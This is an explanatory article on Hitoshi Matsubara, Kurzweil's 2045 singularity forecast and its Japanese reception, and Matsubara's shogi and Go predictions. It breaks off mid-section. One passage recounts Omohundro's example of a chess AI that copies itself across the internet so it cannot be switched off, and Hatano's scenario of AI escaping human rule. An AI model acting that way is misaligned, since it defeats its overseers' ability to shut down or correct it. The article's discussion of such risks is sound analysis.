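# Hitoshi Matsubara on the singularity and Japan's "2045 problem"

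## What was the "2045 problem", and who is Hitoshi Matsubara?

The "2045 problem" (2045年問題) is the Japanese name for the debate over a forecast by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, that machine intelligence will pass human intelligence around 2045 and progress will then become unpredictable. Kurzweil calls that point the singularity. In the mid-2010s, discussion of the forecast in Japan spread from specialists to business magazines, policy briefs and law journals. Hitoshi Matsubara, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher known for his work on computer shogi (Japanese chess), was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) for two years during that period. He has continued to explain AI to general audiences since.

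### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a chip doubles every one to two years. Takuya Matsuda (2012) explained in *技術的特異点* ("The Technological Singularity"), written for a science museum's magazine, that Kurzweil extends this into a law of accelerating returns, under which technologies in general improve exponentially. No single device has to sustain that improvement. In computing, as Hideyuki Tokuda (2015) described in *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* ("Points at Issue over the Singularity"), relays were replaced by vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, each time as the older technology neared its limits. Each advance also contributes to the next, so the rate of improvement itself increases.

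The date comes from a cost calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015) quoted in *編集にあたって* ("From the Editor"). Kurzweil writes that by the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the intelligence created in a single year, for about 10¹² dollars, will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. That much money would buy a billion of the thousand-dollar machines, so he is claiming that each one will match all of today's human intelligence combined. Divided among some seven billion people, 10²⁶ calculations per second comes to roughly 10¹⁶ per human brain.

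The date does not depend very much on the brain figure, even though that looks like the weakest number in the calculation. If capacity doubles every one to two years and the estimate is a thousand times too low, computers would reach the brain's capacity only ten to twenty years later. The date depends far more on the assumption that calculating capacity turns into intelligence.

Tsukamoto, a computer scientist at Kobe University, thought that once machines are more intelligent than people, they will necessarily take over the advance of science. Problems that look hopeless today would then be solved within a few years, a step Tsukamoto thought most people miss when they imagine clever computers. Hiroshi Yamakawa (2015), in *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか* ("What Happens When AI Surpasses Humanity?"), described the mechanism as a recursive cycle, in which an AI designs a more capable AI, which designs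 the next. Yamakawa, who then headed the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango, expected the singularity to be an era lasting several years or more than ten rather than a single moment, because people working with AI would already speed up research before the machines could run the cycle alone.

Tokuda, who had interviewed Kurzweil for the broadcaster NHK, doubted a different part of the argument. Kurzweil told him that nothing would slow down, and after the interview wrote the word "Accelerating" on a card for him. Tokuda countered with the example of Japanese traffic law, which required a robot's makers to fit brake lights and indicators so that it counted as a "vehicle" and could run on a public road. Institutions change at their own speed, and Tokuda thought society would need a long time to decide whether to accept people who had merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects to happen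 with the singularity. His objection concerns how quickly machine intelligence would transform society, not whether machines will become more intelligent than people.

The argument over the curve has continued in JSAI's journal. In *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI Systems Are Evolving Faster than Exponentially"), Hideyuki Nakashima and Ichiro Tsuda (2025) object that Kurzweil counts only how fast a program of fixed size runs on denser chips. Denser chips also hold larger programs, they argue, and the amount of information a program can handle grows faster than its size. They conclude that improvement should be "exponential of the exponential" for the kind of computation that graphics processors do. By that reasoning, 2045 would if anything be too late a date, but it would still have to be shown that larger programs lead to greater intelligence.

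### The debate in Japan

Kurzweil's book had been available in Japanese since 2007, and its ideas influenced the 30-year vision that the telecoms group SoftBank published in 2010. Wider recognition came later. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (November 2015), an article in the advertising company Dentsu's magazine, asked how many people would have reacted to the number "2045" two years earlier, and guessed that the share had since risen quickly. This impression from inside the industry had no survey behind it, but it fits the dates of the main Japanese texts.

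Matsuda did much to establish the phrase. An emeritus professor of Kobe University with a background in physics, he published a book called *2045年問題* in 2013 and presented on the subject at JSAI's annual conference the following year. In his conference paper, also titled *2045年問題*, Matsuda (2014) set the forecast within a gloomy account of the century. Fossil fuels and minerals would run short within decades, and industrial civilisation would either collapse, perhaps back to a stone age, or pass through the singularity into something more than human. He repeated Kurzweil's prediction that around 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. He also expected a wave of unemployment to reach office workers as well as drivers, faster than they could retrain.

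In the paper, Matsuda thought that a conscious AI would take its values from whoever educated it, so Westerners would produce one with Christian values, the Chinese would produce one with a Sinocentric outlook, and Japan might need to build its own. Worry about Japan falling behind recurs in "Humanity and the Future of ICT: 30 Years to the Singularity?", a special feature in the January 2015 issue of the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ). Tsukamoto, who edited it, complained that the singularity was fairly familiar in Europe and America but little known in Japan, where it attracted hardly any research money and had no place in the government's long-term science strategy.

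The most confident contributor was Masayuki Hiroguchi, a consultant at Ricoh Japan. In *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト* ("The Business Impact of the Singularity", 2015), he held that the singularity's arrival was beyond dispute, whether or not people would like the result. He advised companies to develop its core technologies, supply the surrounding ones or find applications. He warned that Japan had started late and that, because this would be humanity's last revolution, a country that lost the race would get no second chance. He was certain because the United States and Europe were pursuing the singularity. Their pursuit is evidence of investment and intent, but it does not show that the technology could be built at all, let alone by 2045.

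In a calmer interview that August, Yamakawa said he hoped for a "soft" singularity, one that people would notice only after it had passed, without large numbers of them being hurt. The same month, NIRA's *人工知能の近未来* (2015) ("The Near Future of AI"), a brief from a Tokyo policy institute, raised the question of AI overtaking people with policy readers and recommended the IPSJ feature.

Kuniyoshi Sakai, a professor at the University of Tokyo, disputed the date in a discussion with the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu, which the monthly *Chuokoron* carried in April 2017. According to FPCJ's *AI and Humans* (2017), an English digest from the Foreign Press Center Japan, Sakai said that claims of a singularity in 2045 "have no scientific basis" and called the fear of AI taking people's jobs at that point an "unwarranted concern". In his own definition, "the singularity will occur at the point that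 humans give up." He worried that people who handed decisions to AI for the sake of efficiency might lose the ability to decide well, and that civilisation would decline.

This criticism of the date has some force. Tokuda had already pointed out that Kurzweil simply projects past trends forward, and that his best-known chart makes the singularity look near by putting the origin of life, farming, printing and the computer on one logarithmic plot. A line through past events cannot show that the trend will hold for another thirty years. But someone can reject the year 2045 and still expect machines to overtake people before or after then.

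### Two meanings of the phrase

Writers who used the phrase also disagreed about what was supposed to happen in 2045. In *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* ("Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence"), written for the IPSJ feature, Matsuda (2014) defined the singularity as the point at which the capacity of AI exceeds that of all humans combined. Matsuda discussed danger as a possible consequence of the singularity, not as part of its definition.

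A year or so later, Hatano (2016) presented a much broader version in *SINGULARITYと法* ("Singularity and the Law"), published in the Hiroshima law school's review. The article opened with the theory that around 2045 AI will surpass human intelligence, acquire consciousness and autonomy, and escape from human rule. In this version, the "2045 problem" was the question of what would happen as a result and whether people could cope with it. Hatano asked whether lawyers would have any place in such a world, and whether software might no longer fit the categories of ownership and control on which the law relies.

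Hatano divided the sceptics into two groups. The first argues that nobody can build a machine with a will of its own while the workings of the human brain remain unknown, so the danger is too remote to be worth discussing. The second accepts that AI will advance and expects engineers to build in safety, as they do with cars and machine tools. Hatano thought the first group was just denying the premise. He argued against the second that product safety works because engineers can usually foresee how a product will fail, but an AI that keeps developing by itself, out of sight, might not stay as friendly as its makers designed it to be.

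The broad definition combines claims that don't depend on each other. A machine could outperform everyone, or be dangerous, without being conscious, and a conscious machine could remain under human direction. Yamakawa cited an example from the American researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which an AI with the simple goal of winning at chess copies itself across the internet because it can't get better at chess if somebody switches it off. Matsuda's conference paper also confused performance with consciousness by treating the Turing test as a test for consciousness, although it measures how well a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A researcher who answered "yes" to the 2045 problem could therefore be agreeing that machines will outperform people, or that they will turn against people as in *The Terminator*, a film that both Matsuda and Hatano discussed.

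### Matsubara's career

Hatano's other fictional example was *Astro Boy* (*Tetsuwan Atom*), Osamu Tezuka's manga about a robot boy with feelings and a sense of justice. Hatano read it as a story of conflict between people and the machines they make, and noted that Tezuka was annoyed by readers who took it for a happy vision of technology. Matsubara was born in Tokyo in 1959, according to his 2018 lecture profile, and was four when the animated version began on television. In 2016 he told *Japan SPOTLIGHT*, the magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation (JEF), that he was charmed by the man who built the robot, while his friends preferred the robot itself.

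He read Freud in junior high school. Matsubara (2017), in *Making Artificial Intelligence with Feeling*, recalled that at university he wanted to combine his interests by making a robot with both intelligence and feelings. He has kept that ambition, and the slides for Matsubara (2017), in *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるのか* ("How Will AI Change the World?"), include the point "Personally, I want to build Astro Boy". At the Finance Ministry's research institute, Matsubara (2025), in *人間の概念を変える人工知能* ("AI That Changes the Concept of the Human"), gave a scientific reason for it. Experts have never agreed on what intelligence is, partly because it exists only inside people and cannot be taken out and examined. A robot that everyone recognised as intelligent would let researchers examine intelligence outside people.

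Matsubara entered the University of Tokyo in 1977, when AI was out of favour; one professor there called the field "rubbish". For graduate work he chose an engineering professor who had listed AI among his research themes but then admitted he knew nothing about it. By his own account, Matsubara became the university's first graduate student to major in AI. He took his doctorate in 1986 and joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a national institute under the trade ministry. Matsubara (2023) recalled in *人生はゲームだ（前編）* ("Life Is a Game, Part 1") that his thesis work was on image recognition and robots because games were not an acceptable research topic in Japan at the time, and that he pursued shogi in the background until he was past thirty.

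In 2000 he became a professor at Future University Hakodate, in Hokkaido. He started a project there in 2012 to have AI write fiction, because he believed that a computer can do anything a person can. A story from the project passed the first screening of a literary prize in 2016. Matsubara openly acknowledged that the program produced the sentences, while people supplied the main components of the plot and chose which story to submit. He was a professor at the University of Tokyo from April 2020 to March 2024, according to the university's notice of retiring staff, *令和5年度退職教員の紹介*. He then moved to Kyoto Tachibana University.

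He had belonged to JSAI since around its founding in 1986, first on the editorial staff. He was its fifteenth president, from 13 June 2014 to 24 June 2016, according to the society's list of past presidents. The *Japan SPOTLIGHT* interview still gives him that title in the July/August 2016 issue, which came out as his term was ending or just after. The IPSJ feature and Yamakawa's interview both appeared during his term, and Google's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in the same period.

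In *人の暮らしに関わるAI* ("AI Involved in Everyday Life"), Matsubara's predecessor as JSAI president, Takahira Yamaguchi, reported that the mass media had interviewed him almost every month since he took office, asking how to develop AI and how people should live with it. Matsubara took over this role as public interest grew, and he had his own reasons to welcome it. He had worked through years when AI research had no money and feared that funding would disappear again if the public did not understand the work, so he deliberately chose subjects laypeople could follow, such as shogi and robot football. He spoke publicly as both an advocate for his field and an expert in it, and being president did not make his views the society's agreed position. When *Japan SPOTLIGHT* asked him in 2016 how much of what people do AI might take over, he used "singularity" in its narrower sense, which concerns ability,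 to mean a stage at which AI makes better decisions on social issues than people can.

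## Does he expect machines to overtake people, and when?

Matsubara expects machines to overtake people, but he leaves the date open. He put this most clearly in a talk on 23 February 2017, on a slide headed "technological singularity" (技術的特異点). He wrote that the abilities of computers will keep advancing and will overtake those of people in the future, and he cited Kurzweil's claim that this will happen around 2045. He concluded that it is unclear what counts as "ability" and roughly when computers will overtake people, but that things are certainly heading that way.

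Matsubara probably expects machines to overtake people, though "heading that way" is weaker than "will arrive" and could mean only that they are getting closer. The slide's first line is a flat prediction, and in the third he treats only the timing as uncertain. Such an expectation also fits the conviction behind his fiction project, that a computer can do anything a person can.

Matsubara mentions 2045 only once in his slides and attributes it to Kurzweil, whereas Matsuda had centred a whole conference paper on that year. The only other future year in the slides is 2033, which comes from an Oxford study of the jobs that computers might take over within twenty years. Matsubara's own comments on timing are vague. He lists things that people do better than computers, such as judging unforeseen situations and creating new value, under a heading that includes "for a while" in brackets. On a slide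 about cities and buildings, he writes that computers are unlikely to produce anything without precedent, again "for a while".

He had a professional reason to be wary of dates. In the same talk he recalled "Simon the braggart", the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in the 1950s that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. A computer did so in 1997, about thirty years late. Simon was right that it would happen but wrong about when, and Matsubara's third line separates those two questions. In a 2018 lecture to a Fujitsu users' meeting, Matsubara said the early hopes came from overestimating computers. By 2025 he had added that researchers also underestimated people, who talk and recognise objects so easily that nobody had noticed how hard these tasks are.

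### What would count as overtaking

The uncertainty about "ability" matters as much as the missing date. When *Japan SPOTLIGHT* interviewed Matsubara in 2016, he spoke mostly of what could happen. He said that learning by itself would give AI "the possibility of becoming much wiser than a human being", and that a computer "could" reach the stage of deciding social questions better than people. He was firmer about literature. The interviewer cited Noriko Arai of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, who thought that reading and understanding literature was among the abilities AI was least likely to replace. Matsubara agreed that people were far ahead then, but believed that an AI with a greater capacity to understand literature would come.

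He made one exception in that interview, for kindergarten and elementary school teachers, who "must be human beings even in the future", because the development of a child's personality should be left to people. This is a view about who should teach, and it doesn't rule out a machine that could do the job. The interview's only timescale, "another decade or two", was for people coming to depend more on AI in daily decisions, which is a much safer forecast than machines overtaking people.

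In 2018 he told the Fujitsu audience that AI had already passed people in shogi and Go. People were still ahead in many fields, he said, but AI would gradually overtake them in one field after another. He had applied the idea to a single field the year before, when he asked on a slide whether the singularity had already come in shogi. Treating each field separately makes the claim easier to check, at least where results can be scored. It helps less with literature, where someone would have to decide what counts as better understanding. It also leaves open whether AI would pass people in the last field soon after the first or generations later.

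Matsubara himself pointed out a further difficulty. In his slides, he described AI research in practice as the attempt to make machines do what only people can do, with whatever machines learn to do then no longer counted as AI. His example was the software that turns phonetic typing into Japanese characters, which once counted as AI. In 2025 he said that nobody called it that any more. If each ability stops counting as intelligence once a machine has it, machines could pass people in one ability after another without any general agreement that machines had overtaken people.

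Greater ability also doesn't settle whether a machine has a mind. The ministry's biographical note to his 2025 lecture lists his book *AIに心は宿るのか* ("Can a Mind Dwell in AI?"). He was impressed that the robot in Astro Boy worried when it found that its idea of beauty differed from people's. In February 2017, the month of the singularity slide, he told an interviewer that he wanted to build a robot that could worry like this, and that this was "still far away". On the slide he was certain only about ability, so machines could overtake people in his sense long before anyone builds the robot he wants.

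### How far he thought machines had come

His fiction and manga projects give a better idea of how far he thought machines had to go. Computers had already beaten professionals at shogi when he started the fiction project, and he wanted to move from intellect to feeling. Matsubara said the team hypothesized that creativity comes from generating many options at random and choosing the best. A program that writes stories would then need to produce natural sentences, make up a plot, and judge whether the result is interesting. Only sentence production worked, using a system his colleague Satoshi Sato had built to turn a story outline into prose with a fixed grammar.

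Matsubara estimated that humans did 80% of the work on the story that passed the first screening of the Hoshi Shinichi Award in 2016 and the computer did 20%, and he added that the team would have to work harder. By his own theory of creativity, even 20% may be too high. Choosing the best option is half of creativity in that theory, and people did all the choosing because the program could not judge what makes a story interesting.

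Matsubara's later projects include programs for composing haiku and manga. According to his University of Tokyo laboratory page, these and the short stories share the purpose of finding out what human creativity is. Two of the projects imitated Osamu Tezuka, the creator of Astro Boy, and Tezuka's own company took part, which removed the copyright problem. For Tezuka2020, the team fed scenarios from Tezuka's works to an AI and generated candidates for a new scenario, which became the manga *Paidon*. Generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) was not yet available, and Matsubara put the AI's contribution at about 10%. TEZUKA2023 used generative AI to help produce a new episode of *Black Jack*, Tezuka's series about a surgeon, and Matsubara put the AI's contribution to that at about 30%.

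| Project | Product | AI's share, by his estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hoshi Shinichi Award entry, 2016 | Short story | 20% |
| Tezuka2020 | Manga, *Paidon* | 10% |
| TEZUKA2023 | Manga, new episode of *Black Jack* | 30% |

These percentages are impressions, and he gave no method for arriving at them. The short story and the manga were different tasks, so the fall from 20% to 10% does not mean that machines got worse. The two Tezuka projects are more alike, and the program's share roughly tripled in the three years between them, which he attributed to generative AI. But the share also depends on how much work the human artists chose to hand over, so a program that contributed 30% of a manga might have been able to do more.

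Matsubara came closest to giving an overall measure of AI's progress in *From the Winter Age of AI, to the Frontier*, an interview with Acaric, a careers magazine for graduate students. It survives in a partly machine-made English translation. The interview is undated, but the profile printed with it places him at the University of Tokyo, where he worked from 2020 to 2024. He compared human intelligence to the top of a mountain. During the AI boom of the 1980s he had told an interviewer that the field was 10% of the way up. He now thought it had reached only 30%, and that the other 70% was up to younger people.

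These figures give a date only if one also assumes how progress will continue. Suppose about 35 years passed between the two estimates. If AI advances at a steady pace, 20 points in 35 years, the remaining 70 points will take around 120 more. If instead it keeps multiplying at the same rate, having tripled in 35 years, it will reach 100 in a little under 40, or around 2060. Kurzweil argues that technology grows in the second way and that the rate itself rises. Matsubara did not choose between the two. He was also encouraging students to enter the field, so he had good reason to stress how much work remained.

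### ChatGPT and after

In his lecture to Finance Ministry staff on 17 April 2025, Matsubara admitted that AI had begun to produce fluent language much sooner than his profession expected. ChatGPT is built on the transformer, a type of neural network, and it writes by repeatedly calculating which word is most likely to come next. AI researchers all knew the algorithm, he said, but none had believed it could produce such fluent language. He attributed this fluency to the sheer quantity of text used in training.

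This admission supports the third line of his 2017 slide. Simon expected too much too soon, while the researchers who knew the transformer expected too little, so specialists have misjudged the timing in both directions. The admission is also a reason not to rely on his own estimates of how far AI has come, including the 30% of the mountain. He knew the method as well as anyone, but was surprised by how much it could do with more data.

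By then he could list results that would have been hard to imagine at the time of the slide. GPT-4 had passed the American bar examination and the medical licensing examinations of both the United States and Japan. It could not pass the Japanese bar examination, which he attributed to a Western model's limited knowledge of Japanese law. That year, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek had reached the pass mark in the University of Tokyo's entrance examination for every stream in the sciences and humanities. He concluded that AI could now comfortably pass written tests of this kind.

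Passing an exam is a lower bar for a machine than outperforming the best people, and Matsubara distinguished between the two. In April 2025, he said AI was still inferior to human experts in many respects on problems with unclear rules and no fixed scope. Newer models are much more capable than the ones he was describing.

The printed text of the lecture contains neither the word "singularity" nor the year 2045. This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because his subject was generative AI and how officials should live with it, and he still said that AI would go on advancing into more fields. He gave no dates even for small predictions, saying that Word and Excel would include generative AI as standard "sooner or later".

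He was no more specific the following year. In *AI Future Talks* (2026), the Tokyo consultancy DEFiDE announced an interview with him on 4 June 2026 about what people should cultivate as generative AI turns from a "tool" into a "partner". According to its summary, he answered that they should keep their ability to ask questions and their will to create, since people still give meaning and value to what AI produces. The announcement includes nothing from him on timing, although its account of the other interviewee, the software engineer Hironori Washizaki, refers to an approaching era of artificial superintelligence. These human strengths resemble those Matsubara listed in 2017, which he said would last only "for a while". The summary includes no such time limit, but a company's short notice is weak evidence that he has dropped it.

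### Could he turn out to be wrong?

A forecast that machines will overtake people at some unspecified time can't be proved wrong, because they could always do so later. It would be almost as hard to prove the forecast right, because the 2017 slide doesn't define "ability". One person could cite the entrance examinations as proof, while another might not be convinced until a robot worries about beauty.

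Even so, the general claim that machines will overtake people rules out the view that some human ability will always be beyond them, which many people held about creativity and literature. The 2018 version, in which machines overtake people field by field, goes further, since it would have looked wrong if AI had spent the decade after Go winning only at games. By 2025, however, Matsubara could report that face recognition was becoming more accurate than people, in addition to the examination results. The field-by-field version has held up well so far, but the general claim remains a conviction about what is possible and is little help to someone planning for 2030 or 2050.

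One way to predict a date is from the growth curve, as Kurzweil does and as Nakashima and Tsuda do in their 2025 correction of him. Suppose a chip of fixed size holds N times as many components. Signals between neighbouring components travel a shorter distance, so a computation that needs only local communication runs √N times faster. The chip also has N times the capacity, and multiplying the two gains gives N^1.5. If N doubles every two years, that product doubles every sixteen months, which is faster than Kurzweil's curve but still an ordinary exponential. Where signals must cross the whole chip, speed does not improve, and Nakashima and Tsuda accept Kurzweil's prediction. Their stronger conclusion, an "exponential of the exponential", must therefore depend on another premise, that a program N times larger can handle more than N times as much information, and on how much more it can handle.

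Nakashima and Tsuda do not propose another date to replace 2045. Their argument changes little for Matsubara because it concerns computing capacity. He never based his expectation on chip density, and he had already said that it is unclear which "ability" to measure.

Other forecasters accept the uncertainty and still make specific forecasts. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. On the forecasting website Metaculus, people assign probabilities to dates for AI milestones. Such forecasts may prove badly wrong, and a single outcome cannot refute a probability near one half. But they specify what the machines must do and by when, so anyone can score them once the date has passed.

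Matsubara's position is equally compatible with machines overtaking people in 2027 or in the next century. He was right that the date was unclear in 2017, and the surprise over ChatGPT supports this. But he could still have given a range of dates with probabilities, and he did not do so on the slide, in the interviews or in the lectures.

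## Why does he argue from shogi and Go, and how far does the argument reach?

Matsubara was much more willing to give dates for shogi than for AI in general. He told the Fujitsu users' meeting in 2018 that shogi and Go were a step ahead of other fields, so watching them should help people forecast what will happen elsewhere. The two games were ahead of most skilled work but behind chess, whose world champion had lost to a computer in 1997.

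Matsubara chose these examples partly because of his own history. The first program he wrote, as a student in the late 1970s, was for shogi, and he recalled in 2023 that he never got it to work properly. Games also make good test cases. In a lecture of 31 May 2015 with almost the same title as his 2017 slides, *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか*, he listed their advantages: the rules are clear, winning and losing provide a score, and strong human players provide a target. He also ranked the games by the number of ways a whole game can be played.

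| Game | Possible games | Best programs, May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10⁴⁰ | Ahead of people |
| Othello | 10⁶⁰ | Ahead of people |
| Chess | 10¹²⁰ | Ahead of people |
| Shogi | 10²²⁰ | Level with professionals |
| Go | 10³⁶⁰ | Amateur 5-dan |

Computers had overtaken people at games in roughly the order of the table, and in 2016 Matsubara extended this pattern to jobs. He told *Japan SPOTLIGHT* that if shogi and Go are complicated enough, then AI would largely replace many equally complicated jobs. A 2018 article in a Government of Japan magazine went further, describing the singularity as "coming closer to reality" because a program had beaten a shogi champion. It also stressed how much more complex shogi is than chess.

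The number of possible games is a poor measure of complexity to apply to jobs. It indicates how much a program would have to search, but nobody can list the legal moves in nursing or management. Matsubara gave a better explanation in 2018: computers mastered games first because games have clear rules and a limited range of things to consider. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A fairly simple job with vague rules is at risk if complexity protects workers, but much safer if vague rules do.

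### His forecasts and what happened

Matsubara and two colleagues came up with the idea for IPSJ's shogi project over drinks after a board meeting. They hoped to beat a top professional, ideally Yoshiharu Habu, by the society's fiftieth anniversary in 2010. But a likely sponsor withdrew, and the financial crisis kept others away. By the anniversary they had reached only the first stage of their plan, a match against Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional. Matsubara, who was responsible for the computer's side, described this in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional Players versus Computer Shogi"), an article from about 2011.

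The society's entry, Akara 2010, consisted of four programs that voted on each move. They searched for about two minutes, and if all four chose the same move, Akara played it. Otherwise they searched further and voted again, for up to about eight minutes, after which Akara played the move with the most points. Gekisashi, the reigning computer champion, had three points, while GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS had two each. Gekisashi's side therefore won any two-against-two split by five points to four, but if no other program chose Gekisashi's move, any two that agreed on another move could outvote it.

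Matsubara told reporters that Akara had a 95% chance of winning. He meant that it was certain to win, taking off 5% because a researcher can't say 100%, but privately he thought the chance was about 75%. On 11 October 2010 Akara won in 86 moves, after Shimizu had used up her three hours and made a mistake while playing at a minute a move. People had helped by choosing an opening for Akara that steered the game away from the slow manoeuvring that programs handled badly.

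Both figures made a win likely, so we can't tell from a single win which was more accurate. But when he spoke for a project, he was willing to add twenty points to his real estimate, which is a good reason to look for results behind any confident number he gave in public.

In the same article he expected computers to be able to beat top professionals by 2015 at the latest. His evidence was that programs had gained about one amateur grade every two years after the mid-1990s, and that he, an amateur 5-dan, had seldom beaten them since about 2005.

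The forecast was about right. In the Denosen, a set of contests between programs and professionals that ended in 2015, the programs won ten games, lost five and drew one, according to Akinori Kubo (2016), in *揺れ動くアナロジー* ("Shifting Analogies"). The professionals won the final series by three games to two, but Matsubara considered it a handicap match in their favour. Each program had to run on one PC, and its opponent could practise against it for months. One professional won because the program broke the rules of the game, and another because he had found a bug that the contest's rules barred the programmer from fixing.

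IPSJ ended its project that October. In the declaration, *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* (2015), Matsubara wrote that it had in effect achieved its goal. He meant that over many games, a program would probably win more often than it lost against a top professional. No top professional had played a program since the project began, so he relied on an analysis of playing strength. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (2015), a paper for an IPSJ workshop that month, also rated the best programs as equal to the best people.

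A direct test came in spring 2017, when the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, holder of the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi. The professional Kazuki Kimura (2018), in *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on AI"), explained that the organisers allowed five hours a side because three seemed too short and six would tire a person out. He thought this gave a human player enough time to show full strength, so the result is harder to blame on lack of time than Shimizu's defeat. Matsubara's deadline of 2015 was therefore correct or at most two years early.

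His record of predictions about Go is weaker. In May 2015 he rated Go programs at amateur 5-dan, far below professionals. That October, Google's AlphaGo beat a professional for the first time. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reports that experts had expected this to take another decade. Before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, Matsubara thought, as he recalled on a slide in 2017, that the version in Google's published paper could not possibly win. Every professional said the same. He thought the program might just have a chance if its learning had gone extremely well since then.

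In February 2017 Matsubara thought that perhaps only the Chinese champion Ke Jie could still beat AlphaGo. By then an improved version had won sixty games in a row against leading professionals, and in May it beat Ke Jie 3–0 (NLI Research Institute, 2017).

He forecast the progress of computer shogi well because he had programmed the game for decades and the programs improved fairly steadily. In Go, a new combination of methods took the best program from amateur level to beating Lee Sedol in less than a year, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from earlier programs. Language turned out more like Go, since ChatGPT's fluency surprised him too. His shogi forecasts are a reason to trust his view of other fields only if those fields will also improve steadily.

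### What he learned from shogi

Matsubara drew five lessons from shogi in the May 2015 lecture. The first was that people find it hard to accept losing to a computer, even though they may know it will happen one day. Some then decide that shogi never had much to do with intelligence. On a 2017 slide he contrasted this with the hundred metres, where nobody minds that a car is faster than a sprinter. He thought people had long ago got used to losing to animals and machines in strength but had never lost in intellect.

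This reluctance can affect the evidence. In Othello, the best human player did not face a computer until 1997, when the computer won easily. Matsubara called this the "tragedy of Othello". He thought shogi might avoid a similar embarrassment by never holding a match at the top level, so that computers would surpass people without anyone marking the moment. He thought other fields might do the same. Shogi eventually held such a match, but only after IPSJ had declared the matter settled. In a profession with no championship, people would have to rely on indirect evidence of the kind he used in the declaration.

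On creativity, Matsubara argued that a program trained on human games can play better than the humans who played them, which many people had believed impossible. He cited two moves from 2013. GPS Shogi won a Denosen game with a move that no person had thought of, and in that year's title match the Meijin copied a new move from Ponanza. A program can learn from human games how to judge a position, then use that judgment to search positions that people never considered.

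In his 2018 lecture *人工知能の進歩と人間の教育* ("The Progress of AI and Human Education"), Matsubara said there were about 100,000 recorded shogi games by professionals and more than a million by computers. Professionals had changed their openings as a result, giving up some old formations and reviving others. He concluded that computers see a much wider part of shogi than people do. But a million games is a negligible share of the 10²²⁰ possible games, so the programs' real advantage must lie in choosing which positions to examine. He also accepted that creativity within a game is limited because the game itself is limited.

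Copying a move is easier than knowing why it works. Habu, now a veteran, wrote in *AIと未知* ("AI and the Unknown", April 2026) that almost every professional uses AI, but that even experienced ones make mistakes once an opponent leaves the lines they prepared with it. He compared this to getting out of a helicopter 1,000 metres up a mountain and having to climb from there without having walked the first part.

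The most widely applicable lesson is that programs can keep improving after they surpass people. A program stronger than professionals has little left to learn from their games, so developers turned to self-play, in which programs play each other and learn from the results. Self-play can also give programs as much practice as developers want in situations that seldom arise between people. Matsubara's example was a king that escapes into the opponent's camp.

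AlphaGo learned from both professional games and games it played against itself. Its developers first trained a network on 30 million positions from professional games, until it could predict the professional's move 57% of the time. They then had versions of the network play each other, which produced one that beat the original in 80% of games. They took another 30 million positions from that version's games and used them to train a second network to estimate who was winning. During a match, the program used both networks to guide its search.

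In 2015 Matsubara wondered whether anyone would still want to make shogi programs stronger once they had surpassed people. Developers evidently kept improving them. Naoto Morooka (2026) reported in *将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に* that programs have become so strong that whoever moves first wins 80% of games in computer tournaments, even with a handicap. Matsubara had pointed out that a perfect strategy for shogi must exist in theory, and this imbalance suggests that programs are getting closer to it. In 2017 he also speculated that computers might one day play shogi that people cannot understand, and asked whether that would be the real singularity.

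Self-play works because the rules determine who won, so even a strange game gives the program a reliable result to learn from. A program that wrote a million contracts or treatment plans for itself would get no such result, so the lesson from shogi and Go applies only to work that can be scored easily and correctly.

### The limits he sets

Sceptics have often been wrong about what computers would never do. According to a book introduction published by Keiso Biblio (2024), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that he expected hardly any more important progress in AI. Matsubara's slides recall Dreyfus's claim that no computer would ever beat the world chess champion. The limits Matsubara himself sees in AI are mostly milder. In his April 2025 lecture he said that AI is good at problems with clear rules and a limited scope, and that it has trouble matching the best people because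 they leave few examples to learn from. He described these as weaknesses of current systems, but he said without that qualification that generative AI does not understand meaning at all.

Mathematics fits the first of these limits well. A proof has to follow fixed rules of inference, and a computer can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

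The same results count against the idea that AI struggles where expert examples are few. An unsolved problem has no worked solution, and only a small number of people could have produced one. A model can still learn from proofs of related theorems. But Matsubara's own account of shogi already showed that a program can also overcome a shortage of examples by generating attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. The shortage matters most where nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one. His second limit is therefore largely a consequence of the first, and it probably holds much better for haiku or diplomacy than for mathematics.

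Software is a harder case for the first limit. Customers who ask for a new feature or a repair to a large system seldom state everything they want, and the programmer has to decide which files, users and exceptions matter. AI agents now often finish such tasks when they would take a skilled person a day or more. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that Anthropic's own model had written nearly all of the company's code contributions in September.

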